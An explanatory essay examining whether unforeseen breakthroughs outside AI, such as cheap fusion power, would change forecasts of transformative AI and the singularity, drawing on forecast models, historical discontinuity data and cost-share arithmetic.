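# Unforeseen technological breakthroughs before transformative AI and their effect on forecasts of the singularity

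## The argument and the forecasts it challenges

A technological singularity is a change in the pace of technology or growth so large that earlier trends are no longer a guide to what comes next. Most people who expect one think it will follow from machines that surpass human intelligence, and their forecasts mostly extend trends in artificial intelligence while leaving other technology roughly as it is. But another breakthrough could come first, such as cheap fusion power, a new way of reaching space, or an advance that nobody has thought of yet. It could bring the singularity nearer, delay it, or change what happens afterwards without affecting the date. This objection has no single founding text, but Kokotajlo (2020) described the view it challenges in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, writing that people by default picture advanced AI "appearing in a world that is basically like the present".

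### The singularity and transformative AI

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, whether through AI, close links between brains and computers, or biological improvement of the human intellect. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045, based on the exponential growth of information technology.

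These are not quite the same event, since Good describes a feedback loop and Kurzweil describes a rate of change, but few people in the field seem concerned by the difference. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way, and all but two were comfortable discussing such an explosion as if it followed naturally from automating AI research.

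Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, is a lower bar than the singularity. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used that definition in a forecast with a median of 2050. Transformative AI could arrive without a singularity, so a forecast date for it, or for very capable AI, is not a date for the singularity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that put a version of Good's argument to AI researchers. The survey asked whether, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was "even chance". The median probability given for a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress was 20% within two years of machines beating people at every task, and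 80% within thirty years.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest forecasting method is to extrapolate a measure of AI ability that has grown steadily. The most widely used measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolates this trend to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", a system so good that a leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

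In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier and began extrapolating a second trend, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today and at 20 for an Automated Coder, and thinks the part above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and so puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. Extrapolating a third trend, AI companies' revenue, gives a similar date. The agreement is some evidence for the forecast, but the same people chose the parameters each time. They concede that they may have leaned towards views they already held, though they tried to choose the parameters before seeing the results.

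Extending a straight trend line assumes that whatever has driven the trend so far will keep driving it at the same rate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has already lasted, but disclaims any confidence over thirty years. Even a steady trend can hide sudden jumps in particular abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, at which AI models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step.

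A second group of forecasts tries to model what drives the line. The main drivers are compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and research labour, which AI itself increasingly supplies. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces this to one main equation:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the speed at which it improves. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents set how quickly returns diminish. When f reaches one half, human labour counts double because people concentrate on the other half of the tasks. At 99%, it counts a hundredfold. As C times S grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve, so better AI does more of the research that improves AI.

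Kwa's median for more than 99% automation of AI research and development falls in 2032 (the note gives both the middle and the end of the year). He calls most of the inputs educated guesses. L and C are both set outside the model. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly on a fixed schedule that runs to 2058. The model includes no feedback from the wider economy to AI. A breakthrough in energy or chips could enter only if somebody changed the curve for C by hand, and the spread of the model's results doesn't include the chance that this will be necessary.

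Survey respondents can choose how they arrive at a date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from a standing panel in April and May 2026. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The definition of AGI was demanding. A commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Strictly, the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system exists.

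That median applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median is some way later. This is a rough estimate, since medians of separate answers need not multiply cleanly. The median also doesn't show what the experts held fixed, since one respondent may have thought about fusion and war while another may have extended the trend on a chart.

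On forecasting platforms, anyone may enter a probability, and the platform combines the entries, which forecasters revise as news comes in. Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, has a long-running question on the first general AI system. Its rules require a single system that can pass a long adversarial conversation test, assemble a model car from instructions, and score well on set tests of knowledge and programming. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report that platform estimates on such questions fell from 50 years away to five years from 2025, or about 2030. These questions ask what will actually happen, so the answers should in principle allow for every kind of surprise, but readers cannot tell from the combined figure whether the forecasters have done so.

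The medians range from 2028 to 2050, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because their forecasts are about different things.

### The conditions attached to the dates

Some forecasters state what conditions their date assumes. Grace and colleagues asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Because this rules out only negative disruption, respondents should ignore a war that shuts down laboratories but can count a discovery that speeds up research. The paper's abstract shortens the condition to "If science continues undisrupted", which omits the distinction between negative and positive disruption.

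The 2023 median under that condition was 2047. A sister question, on when machines could do every occupation, carried no such instruction, and its median was 2116. The survey paper lists the missing instruction, which left respondents free to allow for disruption, among several possible causes of the 69-year gap, but it leaves the gap unexplained. The form of the question also affected the answers. People who had to give a probability for fixed years put the even-odds date 34 years away, while people who had to give a year for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. No one could detect the effect of an unforeseen technology in answers that vary this much with the form of the question.

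The other explicit condition is newer. In its summer update, the AI Futures Project said its forecasts are now "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", which excludes, for example, government intervention to slow AI. The group's earlier supporting documents had implied an adjustment for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming no adjustment. They chose the condition because they think it is more informative than guessing how much slowdown to expect. But the phrase doesn't make clear how to treat surprises from other fields. If a new kind of chip appeared in 2027, the faster pace might count as technically feasible, or the phrase might cover only what is feasible with the technology now in view. The update doesn't address this, though its forecasters do adjust their dates by hand for "unknown unknowns", developments that a forecaster has given no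 probability because they never came to mind.

Other forecasts set looser conditions. In the METR note, Kwa thinks that every sensible model will predict AI outperforming human researchers by the end of 2035, provided that progress does not stall and nobody deliberately slows it. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that current investment and scaling will continue, though they note that a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation could prevent this. These conditions all concern AI slowing down, and they leave out advances in other fields that could speed it up or change the world it arrives in.

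### The argument, premise by premise

Call a breakthrough an advance that makes something newly possible, or far cheaper, within a few years. The objection then runs as follows.

1. Important breakthroughs occur outside AI.
2. Forecasters cannot foresee some of them.
3. Some of the unforeseen ones could arrive before transformative AI.
4. Some of those would affect it.
5. So a forecast that ignores them is too confident, or is aimed at the wrong world.

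The conclusion contains two separate criticisms. A forecast is "too confident" if its range of dates is too narrow. Even a forecast with exactly the right date can be "aimed at the wrong world" if it assumes an energy supply or a balance of power that no longer exists by then.

A breakthrough could change the **date** of the singularity, the **route** to it (what kind of intelligence gets there first, and who builds it), or its **consequences** once it begins. Much cheaper chips would change the date, because they would raise the curve for C in Kwa's model and bring automation forward. Vinge's alternatives concern the route. If biology produced much cleverer researchers, for example, the singularity might come in the same year as before but by a different path. Cheap access to space might change the consequences, since it could leave AI research unaffected and still matter a great deal to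 how far a fast-growing machine economy could spread. All the medians above are dates, so a breakthrough that changed only the route or the consequences would not make them wrong.

The premises are easy to accept because they claim little. They rely on "some" and "could", so the conclusion is also weak until someone estimates how likely a breakthrough is and how far it would move the date. To use invented numbers, a 10% chance that a breakthrough arrives in time and brings the date five years closer would move the average forecast by half a year. By comparison, the forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who work from the same model, were two years apart. The argument also doesn't establish whether breakthroughs would bring the date closer or delay it. A chance of acceleration and a chance of delay can cancel in the average and still widen the range.

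Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The second depends on what "foresee" means. Engineers have discussed fusion power for decades, so if it arrived, only the timing would be a surprise. Forecasters can assign a probability to that timing, but they can't do the same for a breakthrough no one has thought of.

The strength of the third premise depends on the forecast it is used against. If an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028 and the rest follows quickly, there are less than two years for fusion or any other breakthrough to come first, whereas a forecast of 2050 leaves more than twenty. The objection is therefore weakest against the earliest forecasts, at least as far as the date goes.

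The fourth premise concerns engineering and economics, and it has to be argued separately for each technology. An advance changes the pace of AI only if it eases a binding constraint, the input whose scarcity sets the pace. If chips are the scarce input, for example, free electricity will not speed up progress much.

Against the argument's conclusion, defenders of trend-based forecasts can reasonably reply that the trends already include surprises. Kwa points out that AI companies have repeatedly found new things to scale up, and that one or two more could keep progress going. Extrapolating from that history includes the average effect of past discoveries, even if no one can name the next one. Revisions to forecasts partly support this reply. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's median for AGI moved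 from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 at the end of 2024, and was 2035 in January 2026. The reasons he gives are test results, corrected models and time spent with people who expected AGI sooner, none of which is an outside technology. However, this is only about five years of one forecaster's history, and a short run of AI data can reflect only the kinds of surprise that happened during it.

Some published ranges are already very wide. The AI Futures Project reported that in December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. That range leaves ample time for a breakthrough such as a fusion reactor to come first, so it may well not be overconfident about the date. But it does not help someone who is planning for 2050 on the assumption that energy, transport and human beings will be much as they are now.

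## How often unforeseen breakthroughs happen, and which could have been foreseen

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had proved that nobody can predict the course of history. He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He was arguing against "historicism", the belief that history has laws from which one can work out its next stages. The proof appears in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes.

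The argument depends mostly on the premise about knowledge. The case for it is that no one can predict a piece of knowledge in detail without already having it. If a physicist in 1930 could have stated what others would learn about uranium in 1939, the discovery would have happened in 1930.

That seems right, but it only concerns the content of a discovery. People can still estimate how often discoveries happen, just as an insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. People can also predict what a device would do before they know how to build it, as they have with fusion power. Popper's conclusion is also limited to unconditional predictions. An article in Mises Wire mentions a defence of Marx on which he described only tendencies, which might not run their course. Someone who extrapolates a trend in AI can similarly give a date on the condition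 that nothing from outside intervenes. How likely that condition is to hold depends on how often such interventions happen.

The past rate of discoveries is a guide to the future only if they keep arriving at about the same pace. That pace depends on the growth of knowledge, which Popper said nobody could predict. Still, assuming a steady pace is a much smaller claim than knowing what the discoveries will be.

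### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted failed predictions by what the forecaster could have known. He called one kind a "failure of nerve", in which all the facts are available but the forecaster won't accept what they imply. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Distinguished scientists mocked the idea of space travel years after Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth had worked out the equations for it.

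A "failure of imagination" happens when the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't consider that they might exist. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever know the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope proved him wrong by revealing that composition from a star's light, and within fifty years of his death most of astronomy was astrophysics. The physicist Ernest Rutherford mocked people who expected to harness atomic energy. Five years after he died in 1937, scientists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction. According to Clarke, Rutherford had not considered that someone might find a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start.

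Clarke concluded that breakthroughs which depend on undiscovered facts "can never be anticipated", and that no picture of the future is valid if it ignores them. Rutherford's case doesn't quite fit this, because the people he made fun of had already predicted atomic power, although they didn't know the mechanism. A forecaster in the 1930s could therefore have listed atomic energy as a possibility without knowing how it would work or when it would arrive. X-rays are a better example for Clarke, who thought that before Röntgen discovered them in 1895, not even the most daring prophet had suggested that doctors would see inside a living body.

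Clarke's cases don't show how often experts are wrong to call something impossible, because he collected only their mistakes and there is no matching collection of correct judgments. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) draws on Clarke to argue that showing a technology won't arrive means ruling out every version of it, including versions nobody has imagined. But the paper adds that his observations don't necessarily make for accurate forecasts, since people overlook obstacles as well as paths. In Clarke's own account, for example, Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of an automatic computer by 1819 but never finished building one, because the precision engineering he needed didn't exist. People who believed in his machine were right that the technology was possible, but they were about a century too early.

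### A count of past jumps

Estimating how often unforeseen breakthroughs happen requires going through the historical record with a fixed rule. The research group AI Impacts did this to learn whether progress in AI was likely to be sudden, but nearly all its data concern other technologies. Katja Grace, first author of the survey of AI researchers described earlier, summarized the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020).

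For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page it kept updating until 2020, AI Impacts looked for inventions with a reputation for sudden progress, partly by offering a bounty for suggestions. For each one it chose something measurable, such as the length of the longest bridge, and collected historical figures. It then compared each new data point with the value that the earlier trend implied. In the page's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

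A discontinuity counts as "large" if it equals at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. It counts as "robust" if, in Grace's judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. Across 38 trends, the group found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
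|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
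| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

On average, each trend had one large robust discontinuity per thousand years. AI Impacts treats this rate as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because it picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and a random sample would presumably have fewer. But the group examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which could also make the rate too low.

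Even in this sample, where jumps were common, large robust discontinuities accounted for only about 14% of total progress in the average trend. The rest came from ordinary growth and smaller or less certain jumps, which is somewhat reassuring for forecasts that extrapolate trends. But Grace noticed that 15 of the trends had sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect the growth rate to change too, and over a decade or two the new rate could affect progress more than the jump.

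### Which jumps could have been foreseen

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a surprise from new physics. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Grace lists several possible explanations for this jump. Fission was a new physical phenomenon that drew on a kind of energy far denser than chemical energy. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so the effect has a threshold. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives before. Scientists also recognized the possibility late, and by the time they knew a bomb might work, it was already worth a huge effort to build one.

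Clarke dates the discovery of uranium fission to 1939, only six years before the first atomic bomb. A forecaster in 1935 had no grounds for predicting when the bomb would arrive, and by 1940 there were some grounds but little time left to act on them. The war greatly sped up the work. Clarke thought that without it, atomic energy might have taken most of a century to develop.

Superconductors are materials that carry electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature. In 1911 physicists found the first one, mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 kelvin (about −269°C). The record temperature rose slowly over the following decades. A theory published in 1957 explained the effect, and physicists took it to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. The temperature was only 26 years ahead of the trend,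 and the surprise was the material, since earlier superconductors had been metals and alloys. A related ceramic reached more than 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was around 125.

This looks like a failure of imagination, but a good theory had given physicists reason to expect that no such thing would happen. A survey of experts in 1985 would probably have given it a very low probability. The larger jump of 1987 was easier to foresee, because once one ceramic had worked, researchers had an obvious place to look for others. Even so, they had only about a year's warning.

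The transatlantic flight of 1919 needed no new science. Until then ships had been the fastest way across, and they had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were improving more quickly, but none could fly far enough to affect the record. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. With enough range it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But no aeroplane flew the 1,600 miles or so without stopping until 1919. By then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the record liner, so sixteen years of steady improvement appeared in the record all at once.

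The intercontinental missile follows the same pattern, but here the physics makes the jump unavoidable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it travels like a thrown ball. If one ignores the air and the curve of the Earth, the least effort will throw an object a distance R when it leaves at 45 degrees, and its forward speed is then

v = √(gR / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a distance of 1,600 miles this comes to about 7,000 knots, which matches Grace's figure for the shortest crossing. The fastest aeroplane that AI Impacts lists for the same trend, a Lockheed Constellation of 1945, managed 288 knots. A missile that reached the other side at all had to beat it more than twentyfold, and the Soviet R-7 of August 1957 travelled at about 10,000 knots.

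Grace thinks somebody could plausibly have predicted this. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and the formula gives the speed a rocket needs to cross an ocean. A forecaster could have extended the rocket trend to find when it would reach that speed, and predicted a jump in the speed of weapons then. Forecasters had no comparable method for fission, because there was no trend in nuclear explosives before 1939. Even for rockets, though, Grace knows which two curves to compare because she is writing with hindsight. A forecaster in 1940 would have had many rising curves to watch and no assurance that any of them would cross a threshold that mattered.

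Going by her descriptions, only two of the ten events, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, seem to have depended on a recently discovered fact of nature. The other eight involved buildings, ships, cables, guns, aircraft and rockets, and people had planned them in advance. Several teams were preparing to fly the Atlantic in 1919 because a newspaper had offered a prize. Attempts to lay a cable had failed repeatedly before the first telegraph worked. This sorting is rough, and outsiders may not hear of a plan, especially in wartime. But it suggests that people can foresee what most large jumps will be, if not when they will happen, and that perhaps a fifth are unforeseeable.

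### Jumps that did not matter, and breakthroughs that did not jump

A large jump in a measurement can have little practical effect. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it was a commercial failure that never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. About forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city and seems to have been meant mainly to frighten Parisians. The first transatlantic telegraph lasted only about a month. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

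The pattern is fairly general in the data. Measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the small and doubtful ones, while all other measures averaged 0.7. Grace suggests, though this still needs checking, that jumps may come easily in things few people are trying to improve. A single enthusiast can build an extremely large ship, but a measure that many firms compete over has probably been improving already.

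Penicillin, by contrast, is a famous breakthrough that produced no discontinuity in any trend the group examined. The researchers looked at syphilis, a major early use of the drug. American deaths from the disease fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. Penicillin doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the previous drug, but the treatment was far less unpleasant, so more people went through with it. The group also tried to assess whether the total burden of treatment, including side effects, had dropped suddenly, and concluded that it had already been falling fast. These findings cover only syphilis, and a study of another use, such as treating infected wounds, might have come out differently.

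The printing press also caused no clear jump, though the doubling time for the number of books produced in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that did much to start the current era of AI, was only a few years ahead of the trend in labelling images. So the count includes events that hardly mattered and omits some that changed the world gradually.

The count can also miss wholly new capabilities, a limitation that matters more for unknown unknowns. A discontinuity is a departure from an earlier trend, and some capabilities have no earlier trend. Before X-rays were discovered in 1895, nobody kept records of how well doctors could see through flesh. A new capability like that would appear in the count only if it affected something people were already measuring.

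### From a rate to a probability

With those limits in mind, the rate can still give a rough idea of how likely a surprise is before a given date. Suppose there are n technological trends that matter to AI or to the world it arrives in. If each has a chance r of a large robust discontinuity every year, and all are independent, the probability of at least one in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^(nT)

If r is 0.001 and n is 100, ten years contain a thousand chances of one in a thousand. The expected number of jumps is therefore one, and the probability of at least one is 63%. Over three years, the expected number is 0.3 and the probability is 26%. The table also includes results for 24 years, roughly the time left until 2050, and for different assumptions.

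| Assumption | 3 years | 10 years | 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trends, rate of 0.001 | 26% | 63% | 91% |
| 500 trends, rate of 0.001 | 78% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 100 trends, rate of 0.0002 | 6% | 18% | 38% |
| 100 trends, rate of 0.0001 | 3% | 10% | 21% |

The number of trends is the weakest input. Nobody has counted how many are relevant, and it isn't clear that anyone could. Grace notes that one can always define more trends, such as by splitting the speed of cars into the speed of each make, and every split adds another chance of a jump without adding any technology. A jump within a decade looks certain with 500 trends but has an 18% chance with 20.

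The trends are probably not independent either. The 1919 flight broke the trends for passengers and weapons at once. If a hundred trends move in groups of five, they behave like twenty independent trends, and the chance of at least one jump in ten years again falls from 63% to 18%. The expected number of jumps stays the same, but they arrive together, with longer gaps between groups.

The rate could be wrong in either direction. It is too high for ordinary technologies because AI Impacts chose ones prone to jumps. Pooling all the years of all its measures gave the group about 0.02% a year, the rate in the third row, but that figure includes thousands of years of poor ancient records. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, so an average that includes the ancient world may be too low for the present, though better records could explain some of that concentration. There is no clear sign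 that jumps are becoming more frequent, since seven of the nine robust jumps of ten years or more since 1900 had happened by 1960.

The calculation also counts every jump, but the argument about the singularity depends only on jumps that forecasters cannot foresee and that affect AI or its consequences. If a fifth of jumps are unforeseeable, as the rough sorting above suggests, the third row applies. If a tenth would affect AI (an invented figure), the last row applies. If both restrictions apply and are independent, the chance of such a jump within ten years is about 2%.

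The chance of such a surprise in a decade therefore ranges from about 2% to near certainty, depending on inputs that nobody has measured. A forecaster could ignore these surprises without much loss if the low figure is right, but not if the high one is. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about the number of relevant trends and the share of jumps that matter, which the AI Impacts data narrow down far less than they do the rate of jumps.

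### How well old forecasts did

Another test is to score an old list of predictions. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts independently score each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling prediction). A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

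In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed. The futurist Andy Hines had seen much higher scores for other futurists and wondered why this one was so low, so he marked the list himself. He tried to be strict, and passed 49%, with another 25% close. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles.

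Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, but they also said they were not trying to predict particular aspects of the future. Muehlhauser infers their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they considered the items on the main list more likely than that, they must have given each one a probability above 83%, yet fewer than half came true. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he grants that many items were too vague to judge clearly and that there is no rival list from 1967 to compare with theirs.

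About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or less in every other field. Albright attributes this to computing's sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already under way in 1967 and which forecasters could extend. Clarke's predictions in a talk around 1970 were similarly uneven. He was right, though too early, in expecting homes to have a screen, camera and keyboard for exchanging messages and reading newspapers from around the world. He also expected whale ranches, and thought that a few decades of breeding could produce chimpanzee-like servants.

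This record supports extrapolating AI trends, since computing is the field where extrapolation worked. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one list and Albright looked for the explanation after seeing the results. Outside computing, the usual error was to expect breakthroughs that never happened. This weakens the argument that fusion or some other advance will make AI forecasts wrong, because a technology that experts call very likely within thirty years may well have less than an even chance of arriving by then.

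Forecasts of more distant events are also less accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and coworkers of forecasts that gave a year for a particular event. Between 38% and 39% succeeded when the event was up to ten years away, and 14% when it was eleven years away or more. Tests over more than 25 years are rare, and the paper identifies perhaps two, one of them Albright's.

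These scores count only the predictions forecasters made, so someone who makes ten safe ones and misses the most important invention of the century gets full marks. Kahn and Wiener scored best on computers, but even there they didn't foresee how small and cheap the machines would become, and imagined people using terminals connected to a huge central computer.

In 1937 the sociologist William Ogburn directed a report on new inventions for the American government, described in Time's *Whither Technology?*. The report picked out thirteen inventions that the country should study at once, including television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning and the mechanical cotton picker. These five all went on to spread widely. The list left out nuclear energy and the electronic computer, and engineers had both working within about ten years. It was meant for inventions already in sight, so it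 is hardly fair to criticize Ogburn for these omissions. Someone could have argued for including the computer, since Babbage had worked out its principles more than a century earlier, but no one could have made a similar case for a fission reactor, because nobody had yet discovered fission.

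## What cheap fusion would change

Cheap fusion power is unlikely to start a singularity by itself, because energy is too small a part of what an economy spends. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He asked what kind of innovation could speed up growth as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, and ruled out any improvement confined to one small sector.

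Hanson divides history into eras of roughly steady growth. The hunter-gatherer population, his measure of the economy at that time, doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Output in the industrial era doubles about every 15 years, which is 60 times as fast again. Another jump of between 60 and 250 times would bring the doubling time down to somewhere between three weeks and three months. (The essay gives a week to a month, which is faster than its own factors imply.)

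Two jumps are weak evidence for a third, and Hanson admits that the record gets more speculative the further back it goes. He also wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the published essay opened a bit too boldly, because his last draft said only that such a change "may" come.

Hanson's argument against small sectors as the source of the next jump doesn't depend on the pattern continuing. In rich countries, energy, transport, farming, mining, communications and construction each make up a small percentage of economic activity. About two thirds of income goes directly to wages, and he thinks much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. He therefore expects the jump to come from machines that can replace human workers.

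The arithmetic is simple. If an input makes up a share s of total cost and becomes k times cheaper, total cost falls from 1 to

1 − s(1 − 1/k)

Suppose energy is 5% of an economy's costs and fusion makes it ten times cheaper. Total costs fall by 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. Even free energy would save only 5%. If labour is two thirds of costs and becomes ten times cheaper, the saving is 60%. Either saving happens only once, so it makes people richer but doesn't permanently raise the growth rate unless it also speeds up invention.

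The formula assumes that people keep using inputs in the same proportions. In practice they would find new uses for cheap energy, such as turning seawater into fresh water, so the long-run gain would be larger than the cost share implies. Hanson also says that nobody knows precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose, so he cannot easily rule out that it began with a cheaper input in one small sector. Still, anyone who thinks cheap fusion could cause a singularity directly has to explain how a saving of a few percent would lead to growth sixty times as fast.

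Fusion could also act indirectly, by bringing forward the AI that causes the singularity. The size of this effect depends first on electricity's share of AI's cost.

### Electricity's share of the cost of AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, recently estimated that a typical American data centre whose computing equipment can draw one gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year. The inputs to Epoch's model imply that electricity accounts for about 7% of this. Running at 71% of capacity, with another 14% for cooling and other overheads, the centre uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 8.34 cents each, that costs about $590 million.

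Electricity's share of the yearly cost depends on how long the hardware lasts, because hardware is most of the cost. The share is about 4.5% if the computing equipment lasts three years and about 8.4% if it lasts seven. An older study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), put energy at 2 to 6% of the cost of developing a leading model. That study included research staff's salaries and equity, which made up 29 to 49% of the cost, while Epoch AI's model covers only the data centre. For AI development as a whole, 5% is a reasonable round figure.

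Suppose, then, that electricity is 5% of the cost and fusion makes it free. The same budget buys 1/0.95 times as much compute, or about 5% more. If the compute used in training grows fivefold a year, it grows by that amount in

365 × ln(1/0.95) / ln 5 ≈ 12 days

With a 7% share, the gain is 16 days. The gain is longer if compute grows more slowly, because the same 5% or 7% then takes more time to accumulate. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as in Thomas Kwa's model, free power at a 7% share saves about four weeks. Forecasters using the same model differ by two years, which is much more than either gain.

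### When power cannot be bought in time

The objection to this calculation is that the price of electricity doesn't include the cost of waiting for it, and some AI companies can't get power when they need it. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt centre costs about $7.9 billion a year excluding electricity, and most of that cost continues whether or not the computers are running. A finished centre that waits a month for its power connection therefore wastes up to about $660 million, more than a year's electricity would have cost.

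The effect on AI progress could be large if the shortage lasted. Suppose limited power holds the growth of compute to twofold a year, when it would otherwise be fivefold. After three years, compute would have grown 8 times with the limit and 125 times without it. At the faster rate, AI companies would have reached the eightfold level after about 15 months, so the limit would have delayed them by 21 months. Removing it would therefore speed up progress by far more than the 12 days estimated from the cost share.

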